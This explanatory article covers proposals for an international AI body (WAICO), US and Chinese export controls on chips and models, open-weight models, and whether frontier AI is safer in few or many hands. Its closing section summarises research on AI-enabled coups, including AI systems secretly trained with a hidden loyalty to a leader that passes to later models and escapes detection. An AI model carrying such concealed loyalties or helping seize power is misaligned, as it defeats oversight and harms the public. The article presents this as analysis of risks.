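# Proposals for an international AI cooperation body, and resistance to concentrated control of frontier AI

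## Frontier AI, international bodies and two kinds of concentrated control

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a treaty body for artificial intelligence based in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement a year later, but the United States, Japan, India and the European Union's member states did not.

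WAICO is one answer to an older argument about who should hold the most capable AI systems and who should make the rules for them. Proposals for an international body range from a training centre for officials in poorer countries to an inspectorate that could forbid a company to build a particular model. The reasons for resistance also vary. Some governments refuse to let outsiders regulate their technology, while others worry more about having none of their own. The companies that build the systems have their own objections.

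### Models, weights and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and answer medical questions, unlike a program that only plays chess. A model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

As of December 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models. The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese developers and are some months behind.

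A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file, and anyone can download, run and modify it. If the model is closed, the developer keeps the file and customers send requests to its servers, so the developer can cut a customer off. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) uses Kimi K3 as its example of an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, just before the Shanghai conference of July 2026. In August it ranked third on the Vals Index of models, behind two of Anthropic's closed Claude models. The American chipmaker Nvidia also publishes open weights, so the split between open Chinese models and closed American ones is not complete.

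A developer or its government can end the open release of model weights. According to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House, Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should be able to download the companies' model weights. A ban would restrict access to future models but would not remove copies already on foreign machines.

Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Running a model takes compute even if the download is free. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer holds in memory, so a country without a data centre has to rent someone else's machines to run it. Compute is also very unevenly spread. According to the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, as summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China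 divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the US has roughly 75% of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries.

### Organisations, forums and coalitions

Diplomats use "body", "initiative" and "partnership" loosely, although the arrangements these words describe differ greatly in law. An international organisation is a body that states set up by treaty, with its own organs, budget and legal standing. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, has a secretariat in Geneva and a council of all its members, and a state that joins accepts trade rules and a procedure for settling disputes about them.

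A forum is a regular meeting of states or experts that can hold discussions and make declarations but cannot set binding rules. The G7, the yearly meeting of the leaders of seven rich democracies, is a forum. Tanner and colleagues record that its leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian in June 2026, including one on protecting children online. A government that ignores such a declaration may embarrass itself but does not violate a treaty.

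A coalition is a group of selected states that cooperate on shared terms and can exclude others. In trade, for example, negotiators finished an agreement on electronic commerce in 2024. Its supporters asked the WTO to add it to its rulebook, but did not get the required consent of all members. In March 2026, 67 members with about 70% of world trade declared that they would go ahead among themselves through interim arrangements, according to eTrade for all, a development partnership led by the UN's trade body. This gave them a text they could start to use, although it would not cover the whole WTO membership.

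WAICO is an international organisation, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum, and Pax Silica is a US-led coalition on AI and its supply chains.

A body's legal form does not determine how much power it has. States can set up an organisation with a headquarters and a budget but no authority over anyone. It might only do capacity building, which means providing training, technology and funding to help countries develop or use AI. A body that supervises states or companies needs verification, meaning checks that they keep to an agreement, as nuclear inspectors do when they measure stocks of uranium. Even a strong organisation depends on its members' goodwill. The WTO's appeals body, for example, stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

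### From signature to a binding treaty

Signing a treaty does not usually bind a state to its obligations. Until the state ratifies the treaty, the general law of treaties requires little more than that it refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound. Normally, a parliament approves the text and the government deposits a document recording the state's consent. The treaty enters into force, meaning it starts to bind, once enough states have ratified it.

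The High Seas Treaty, which covers marine life in waters beyond any state's jurisdiction, took about two years and four months to enter into force after opening for signature, even with an energetic campaign behind it. It opened for signature on 20 September 2023. According to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*, the sixtieth ratification came on 19 September 2025 and started a 120-day countdown to entry into force on 17 January 2026.

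Negotiators choose how many countries must ratify or accept an agreement before it takes effect. The African free trade agreement, whose text is in the CYRILLA legal database, required 22 ratifications and then a 30-day wait. The electronic commerce agreement needs 45 acceptances. A low threshold lets a body start early with few members, while a high one gives it more weight at the start but may prevent it from starting at all.

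A treaty that enters into force binds only the states that have ratified it. Changeur noted in *NGO OceanCare welcomes entry into force of High Seas Treaty* that the United States and Russia had not ratified the treaty when it took effect. Both countries avoid its duties but also lose influence over it. The parties will choose the seat of the treaty's secretariat at their first conference. When the US State Department welcomed a joint bid by Belgium and Chile, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied at the ministry's regular press conference on November 25, 2026 that the United States "has no say". China opposes the bid, so Guo was not neutral, but he was right on the formal point because non-parties have no vote.

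Ratification can also leave members of a decades-old body under different rules. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) includes a map showing that Côte d'Ivoire was applying the amended version of the WTO's agreement on intellectual property while neighbouring Ghana was applying the old one.

WAICO is partway through this process. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), described it as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" and called the 29 signatories founding members. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by November Chinese officials counted 38 founding members. In treaty law a signatory is not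 yet a party, so the figure measures political support more than legal commitment. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China was the first country to do so. At the ministry's regular press conference on 9 November 2026, Guo was still speaking of getting the organisation "up and running".

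Most of the signatories belong to the Global South, the term in UN diplomacy for the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. Chatham House applies the label to all 29 original signatories, which is too broad because they include Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

### Two meanings of concentrated control

People who object to "concentrated control" of AI may mean either of two things, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments.

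Concentration of capability means that a few states or companies hold the best models, chips and expertise. The compute figures are one measure of it. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the UN panel's report attributes the gap between countries to unequal capacity to influence how AI develops as well as to unequal access. A country whose ministries and firms all use American or Chinese models has access but may have no influence over how those models develop.

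A central authority is an international body with power to make or enforce rules on AI for many states. The European Union is the nearest thing in existence, since its AI Act lays down common rules for 27 countries. Nothing comparable covers the world. Worldwide, then, concentration of capability is a present fact and a central authority is a proposal, and it is easy to treat the proposal too kindly or too harshly for that reason. (A government's grip on AI companies at home is a separate subject, and neither term covers it.)

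At the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Chinese officials presented their country's cheap, open models as a public good that could narrow inequality in AI between countries. The American objection is to rule-making, and accepting it would leave the American share of the world's compute unchanged. The Chinese complaint is about who has the technology, and wider distribution of models and chips would partly address it without a new rule-making body.

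Chinese officials also don't want a strong rule-maker over China. At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's regular press conference on October 26, 2026, Guo said that every country has a right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development", which is an argument against concentration of capability. In the same answer, he argued against outside authority by calling for respect for digital sovereignty, a state's claim to decide how digital technology is built, used and governed on its territory. The two objections are compatible, and many smaller governments probably hold both.

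A country with no frontier AI company might welcome a requirement that an international body license every training run above a certain size. The country would gain a vote on what Anthropic or Moonshot may build and give up nothing it now has. Such a country opposes concentration of capability but does not object to a central authority. The United States would probably take the opposite view, for the reasons its officials gave in July.

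The licence might also worsen the problem the small country originally complained about. An established company can pay for lawyers and safety tests and wait months for approval, but a newcomer in Brazil or Indonesia may not be able to. The few licence holders would then be accountable to someone, but other companies would find it harder to join them.

If developers publish increasingly capable open-weight models, more countries can hold one, and capability becomes less concentrated. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model, no single owner can withdraw it. To enforce rules on its use, an authority would have to monitor chips or users in many countries, which is more intrusive than supervising a handful of laboratories.

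The strength of these effects depends on the design. A licence required only for the largest training runs would barely affect newcomers, and a body could pair licensing with shared computing time for poorer members. Even so, the example shows that a measure against one kind of concentrated control does not necessarily help against the other.

The consultations before the UN dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, which hint at a division of opinion. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity building is a remedy for concentrated capability. Safety rules need someone to make them, and binding rules also need someone to enforce them. The governments' ranking is an average, and it does not prove that they would reject such rules.

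### Timeline

- October 2023: China publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles.
- 26 July 2025: China proposes a world organisation for AI cooperation, a date that CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, confirms.
- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, which sets up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI.
- 6–7 July 2026: The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva.
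- 16 July 2026: Twenty-nine states sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.
- August 2026: The United States drafts a letter telling 35 partners to choose between its coalition and WAICO, still unsent on 17 August according to Diarra (2026), in *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition*.
- 29 September 2026: AI companies sign a White House accord of voluntary commitments.
- 6 November 2026: China's legislature votes to ratify the WAICO agreement, as reported in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

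## The argument that AI could become an "exclusive game"

Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Reuters' *China's Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025) reports that he warned AI could become an "exclusive game" and complained that its governance was "still fragmented". He named a shortage of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent as obstacles. According to Sobhan's *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025), Li presented the new organisation as a way to keep AI from becoming "the preserve of a few countries and a few ...".

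His remedy was mainly to widen access to AI. CGTN (2025) lists universal and inclusive access first among his three proposals, and a Reuters text reposted as *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* reports that he called for all countries and companies to have equal rights to use AI. He did not name the United States, whose government three days earlier had published a plan to sell far more American AI to its allies.

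A year later, China's president, Xi Jinping, was more pointed. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". That phrase could only describe the United States, whereas Li's phrase about a few countries could also describe China. Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Washington restricts chip sales on national security grounds, and PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* treated the speech as a rebuke to those restrictions.

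At the same ceremony, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Guterres, 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*). Besides this concern about who makes the rules, he complained that computing power, data and expertise "remain concentrated". He was a guest and praised his hosts warmly, so his support for their organisation counts for somewhat less. But his worry about AI was not only politeness, since earlier that month in Geneva he had described AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent".

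None of the three men set out a formal argument. Put as one, it has four premises:

1. A few countries and companies hold frontier capability.
2. They keep others out on purpose.
3. Being kept out does serious harm.
4. A new international body would widen access.

The case for founding such a body is weak if any of these fails. For example, if Kenya lacks AI data centres because they cost too much, and nobody is shutting it out, it needs money and cheap electricity more than a treaty against exclusion.

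### How much a few countries and companies hold

The newest estimate of where the world's AI chips are comes from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

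The UN panel's older figures, 75% and 15%, match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counted known machines instead of shipments. Its database covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. The two methods have different gaps but give almost the same American share, so that share is fairly believable. China's share is harder to estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems, and smuggled chips go unreported.

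Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures different chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. The unit ignores differences in memory and software, so it only roughly reflects what a chip can do in practice.

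Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading model developers, rent nearly all their compute, mostly from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. American cloud companies also build data centres abroad, so the American share of AI chips is probably higher when measured by ownership than by location. The host government can tax and regulate these data centres, but the owner decides who rents the chips.

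The count of leading models is less lopsided. Stanford University's annual AI Index lists 50 notable models from American companies in 2025 and 30 from Chinese ones, up from 15 the year before, according to The Next Web (2026). *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, Data Party THU's repost of the index's charts, gives China 31, South Korea five, and Canada, France and Britain one each. It also lists 19 models from OpenAI, 12 from Google, 11 from Alibaba and seven from Anthropic. By that count, these four companies, one of them Chinese, made more than half of the world's notable models. However, the index's editors judge which models are notable, and the number of models doesn't measure how good the best one is.

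Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the top American model only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* says this comparison is based on Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Models that get similar votes on everyday questions can still differ more on long and difficult work.

Money is the most unequally distributed resource. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, including $218 billion in California, and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to the same index. CIW cautions that Chinese state funds also invest heavily, which complicates the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

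Talent is more mobile. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number moving there had dropped 89% since 2017. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per person, but neither has produced a frontier model, so talent alone is evidently not enough to build one.

Li was right that a few hold the frontier, and China is one of them. It is a distant second in compute and investment and a close second in models. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from minerals to finished services. Even the United States cannot build a frontier model entirely by itself, because Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on them.

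### How the United States restricts chips

The United States deliberately excludes China. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China and said it would normally refuse them. The rule applied to chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for how fast they exchange data with other chips. The second mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and slow links between them leave chips idle. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. The rule also covered chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and it restricted sales of chipmaking equipment.

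The department cited security, arguing that China's armed forces could use such chips to design weapons, including nuclear ones, and to plan operations faster, and that Chinese authorities could use them for surveillance.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing speed but had slower links and so fell below the second threshold. In October 2023 the department dropped the test for link speed and relied instead on total processing power and processing power per unit of chip area, so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many small chips. The new rule covered both products. It also extended licensing to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad and to more than forty other countries, to stop traders from shipping chips to China through those countries. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a much slower processor but fast memory, so it was poor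 for training but quite good for running models.

In December 2024 the department restricted the sale to China of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. AI chips depend on this memory, and only three companies, two South Korean and one American, made it in quantity. The controls help explain why Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has not filled the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

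The broadest rule came in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have sorted all countries into three groups: about eighteen close allies with nearly free access to chips, China and other arms-embargoed countries with no access, and most of the rest with limits on how much they could buy. It also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. For governments in Africa or Latin America, this was the closest any state had come to writing Li's "exclusive game" into law. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, objecting that it reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status.

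Policy towards China also loosened, though unevenly. The administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and told Nvidia in July, less than two weeks before Li's speech, that it would grant them. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department wrote this into its licensing policy in January 2026. It now judges applications for chips up to about the H200's level case by case, and by default still refuses applications for stronger ones, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series. One condition, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes, is that exports to China must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.

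IFP, a think tank in Washington, doubts that exporters can meet that condition. It argues that factories are already at capacity and that a production line making H200s for China could instead make newer, faster chips for American buyers, so each exported H200 takes more computing power from the United States than it gives China. This argument holds only while factories can't expand output, and they struggled to expand it in 2026.

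The stated reason for these rules was security, but a government that sells a restricted chip for a share of the revenue is also acting for other reasons, including trade and the wish to stay ahead. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study for the American research group C4ADS, says openly that states have an interest in keeping a lead in these chips.

### Leaks, and a pile of chips in Hong Kong

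Nvidia chips also reach China despite the restrictions. Kondi used Chinese government records and trade data to trace them through university purchases, Southeast Asia and a $4.6 billion importer. Epoch AI found one such trail in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. Even the low estimates would mean a large illegal trade. But smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support, and export controls have evidently kept China's share of world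 compute far below what its industry could afford.

Li's complaint about the supply of chips has since become harder to sustain. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, a personal newsletter that relays Reuters reporting, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November to enter mainland China. Beijing had let some through but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so by Epoch's measure this stock is nearly as large as its middle estimate for all the chips ever smuggled into China. If the report is right, Beijing is now causing part of China's shortage itself, presumably to protect demand for Huawei's products.

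### Restrictions on everyone else

Most countries are not in China's position. Since cancelling the three-group rule, the American government has mostly tried to sell them AI, and a ministry in Ghana can subscribe to an American model much as a British one can. Price, electricity and credit limit its access to AI more than any prohibition does. China's argument that countries are being deliberately excluded therefore fits its own case much better than that of the countries it is speaking for.

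A US government order of 12 June 2026 complicates this. It required Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that it had to switch the models off for all customers to comply, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government soon withdrew the order, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

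The order seems to have been a hurried reaction to a safety problem rather than a plan to keep a monopoly, since Americans lost access to the models too. But the US government based the restriction on nationality, imposed it overnight, and could use the same instrument again. Whether safety justifies keeping AI in few hands is a separate question.

China has been considering similar controls. On 8 July 2026, eight days before 29 states signed the WAICO agreement, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had held talks with Chinese developers about limiting foreign access to their models. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which covered both open and closed models, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). Officials also considered making the theft or leak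 of AI technology a national security offence. The limits might apply only to future models, and Beijing might never adopt them.

On 16 October, the commerce ministry formally proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would require a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that it wanted to prevent misuse. Exporters must register in advance until the ministry issues a final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New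 Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These rules are milder than a ban and, as written, restrict open models less than the cancelled American rule restricted chips. But they rest on the same reasoning Xi had criticised in July, because a state is deciding on security grounds what foreigners may have. They also favour access through an app, which the provider can end, over possession of the weights.

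### Open-weight models as a way in

Open weights are the best objection to the idea that AI could become an exclusive game. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded nearly a billion times, according to a South China Morning Post figure that Chatham House cites. This happened without a treaty. The figure overstates the number of users, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly, but many companies and universities outside the two leading countries now have a capable model that nobody can take back.

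Anyone who downloads an open model still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would fill the memory of twenty H200s, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Servers usually have eight H200s, so a user needs three servers, and the spare memory is used to process requests. A large university or a central bank could afford that, but serving a country's schools would take many times more. Smaller open models run on a single chip and are good enough for translation or routine office work, so a country can do a lot with AI while staying well behind the frontier.

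Users of an open-weight model also depend on its developer for the next version. They can adapt the model they have, but few could train its successor.

### What countries lose

People who warn of exclusion conflate three kinds of harm: losing income, depending on foreign suppliers and having no say in the rules.

Lost income is the hardest to demonstrate. Guterres said in Shanghai that hundreds of billions of dollars of private money go into AI while many developing countries receive "just a trickle". Missing an investment boom is not quite the same as losing income. A country can grow richer by using AI built elsewhere, as many did with imported computers, and its users gain from cheap models wherever the profits go. Countries that own no AI companies could become poorer in absolute terms if AI profits grow large and replace local wages, but this is a forecast.

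Selling compute is one way to share in the income. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), models trade in AI computing among 85 countries to see whether poorer ones with cheap electricity could export it. Several could produce it cheaply, but chips make up most of the cost and sell at similar prices everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. A country with a 15% cost advantage would lose it if lenders charged slightly higher interest and customers worried about their data. Lokshin concludes that credible institutions matter more than electricity prices, and that political alignment with buyers also matters. On this account, distrust and expensive finance do much to keep poorer countries out of the business, and would still do so without any export controls.

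The evidence for dependence is better. Foreign users of Fable 5 lost access to it for more than two weeks in June because of a letter they had never seen. The harm was small, since Anthropic's other models kept working and rivals had their own, but a hospital or tax office that had built its systems on Fable 5 alone would have struggled. Losing every American model would be far worse. Chinese limits would also do damage. The Straits Times expected costs to rise for many businesses if Beijing restricted its models, because those models are cheap.

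Building AI capacity at home reduces this dependence less than governments might hope. Liu and Turobov distinguish activities that a country's own companies control from those that merely take place on its soil. Vietnamese firms hold one position in the AI supply chain, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Foreign owners can move such work elsewhere. Sovereign AI projects, which governments support to gain their own computing power, made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and companies seem to own most of them. The chips are American regardless of who owns the projects. China has gone further than anyone else in making its own chips, but it is still 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as the United States, according to Epoch AI's model.

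The third harm is that the countries affected have no say. The officials in Washington who drafted the three-group rule decided how many chips more than a hundred governments could buy, and those governments had no vote on it. Foreign users won't have a vote on China's final list either. Guterres told the Geneva dialogue that every country had a seat at the table "for the first time", which implies that many had none at earlier meetings. But a seat does not amount to influence, because Washington and Beijing can restrict exports without the permission of a UN meeting.

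### What a new body would have to supply

Widening access could mean handing out chips, models, money or training. They differ enormously in cost and in whose consent they need.

Chips would make the largest difference and are the hardest to get. Nvidia sells under American rules, and the United States has not joined WAICO. Huawei could be another source, but its output is a tiny fraction of Nvidia's, and Chinese customers want it first. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's showpiece data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest. A body could instead rent time in existing data centres and share it among members. That would be cheaper and quicker, but the data centres' owners could still cut off access.

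Open models are already available, so a cooperation body would add little by distributing them. It could instead pay engineers to adapt them to languages that companies neglect, or run them on shared machines for members that lack their own.

Guterres promised in Shanghai to recommend a Global Fund for AI that would help developing countries build capacity, and said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. A fund of $1 billion would be generous by the standards of development aid, but would equal about a third of one per cent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. It could pay for a great deal of access to existing models, but would not be enough to develop frontier models.

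Training is the cheapest form of help, and the one China has promised most concretely. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, or about eight people per country per year across roughly 130 countries. Eight well-trained officials can help a small government buy AI sensibly and write better contracts, but training does not provide a data centre.

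A body could also guarantee that members will keep access to the models and chips they already use, which neither the market nor a training course does. A guarantee for American models and chips would need the consent of the US government, which has not joined. China could guarantee access to its own models without another government's consent. Its export list is still a draft, so it could add an exemption for WAICO's members.

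## Should frontier AI be held by few or by many?

Wider access to AI also spreads the means to do harm. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help either the bank or a thief. Some people therefore want only a few holders to have frontier AI, even though that would concentrate capability in the way Li and Guterres complained about. Others think a sole holder would be the greater danger.

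### Why fewer holders might be safer

The safety case for letting only a few developers hold frontier AI rests on three claims: wider access spreads dangerous capabilities, each extra developer adds another chance of a disaster, and competition makes developers less careful.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the danger of wide access in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group with step-by-step help from an AI system could do far more harm, especially with a virus, because it spreads by itself.

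Defenders can use the same systems as attackers, so the case for sharing them widely depends largely on which side gains more. Hendrycks and his co-authors would let a technology spread freely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They think biology favours attack because a vaccine takes longer to develop than a virus takes to spread. They think attackers also have the advantage against power grids and water systems, whose operators can leave known software flaws unrepaired for years because they cannot switch the machinery off. They accept that defenders do better with software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser.

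This is an argument for restricting particular abilities. A country can have a good tutoring model without having one that designs viruses, but a general-purpose model may have both abilities. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing them.

The evidence on biology is incomplete. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some models without safeguards already beat experts on virology tests, but growing a virus takes laboratory skill that a written test doesn't measure. Software attacks need no laboratory, and *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 essay about Anthropic's Mythos model, says the model lets small groups attack valuable digital infrastructure faster and with less expertise. The essay predicts that rival developers' models, and eventually open models, will match it.

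The claim about extra developers covers accidents as well as misuse. If a developer loses control of a very capable system, people everywhere could suffer. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the first atomic test. Before that test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that governments in an AI race would accept a risk above 10% rather than lose.

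### How racing erodes caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of such a race in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains and extends. Each developer chooses how much safety to build in, and more safety means slower progress. The developer with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance that no disaster follows. If all n developers are equally likely to win, each can expect

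payoff = S × [1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n]

where S is the expected chance of avoiding disaster and e measures how much a developer minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

If e is 0, the bracket equals 1 and every developer wants S to be as high as possible. If e is 1 and there are ten developers, the bracket is one tenth. A developer that cuts safety then improves its own chance of taking the whole prize, while everyone shares the extra risk. Its rivals have the same incentive, and once they all cut safety, none is more likely to win than before, but S is lower.

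Reducing the number of developers is one way out of this trap, and lowering e is another. A windfall clause, a developer's promise to share very large profits, lowers e by making losing less painful, without reducing the number of developers.

Newer models give mixed results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two of them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms, which keep racing if the risk of disaster is low but stop if it is high enough. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do.

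People behave somewhat as the race model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but increased the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and company executives may behave differently from volunteers in a game. But the players bore their own risk, so they had more reason to be careful than a developer whose mistakes would mostly hurt other people.

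A monopolist has no competitors to fall behind, but the experiment also suggests that a developer with a comfortable lead might be fairly careful. If so, the world might not need a monopoly.

### What a sole holder could do

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can leak a document or resign. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, describes how AI could remove this check. It covers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

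Frontier AI systems could help a small group take over a country. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI project could build systems with a hidden loyalty and have them pass it on to every later generation, including those the armed forces buy. A few people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to outplan everyone else.

Forethought illustrates this with a fictional American project in 2030. Its director replaces the human researchers with obedient AI systems, has them hide a loyalty to him in all later models, and eventually orders army robots to surround the White House. The story assumes that armies will give machines control of a great deal of force, which they may not. It is still worrying without that assumption, because nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect the hidden loyalty. Rival developers could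 supply that expertise, which is one reason Forethought rates the risk as significantly higher with a sole project. It still considers the risk serious with several projects, since a chief executive could monopolise access to the AI inside a company.

Power can also shift without a coup. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, warned in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that gradual changes could leave a small elite in control of political and economic decisions. A sole developer could start by charging high prices or by selling the public a weaker model than it uses itself.

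Concentrated control can also make mistakes harder to find and correct. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that too much centralisation creates "brittle single points of failure" when the central authority errs. Competing laboratories have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, and they try different methods. If a monopoly chose a poor method of controlling its models, no one else would have a better one ready.

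Other countries may also refuse to tolerate a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a hypothetical American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that China would see the site by satellite and respond. China would suffer if the Americans lost control of the system and would be at their mercy if they kept it, so it would have a reason to sabotage the project either way. It would have much less reason to sabotage a laboratory it partly owned, so this objection applies mainly to national monopolies.

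Concern about coups can also be a reason against having more holders. The Mythos essay argues that as hacking ability spreads, a smaller group can cause enough disruption at the right moment to help a coup succeed.

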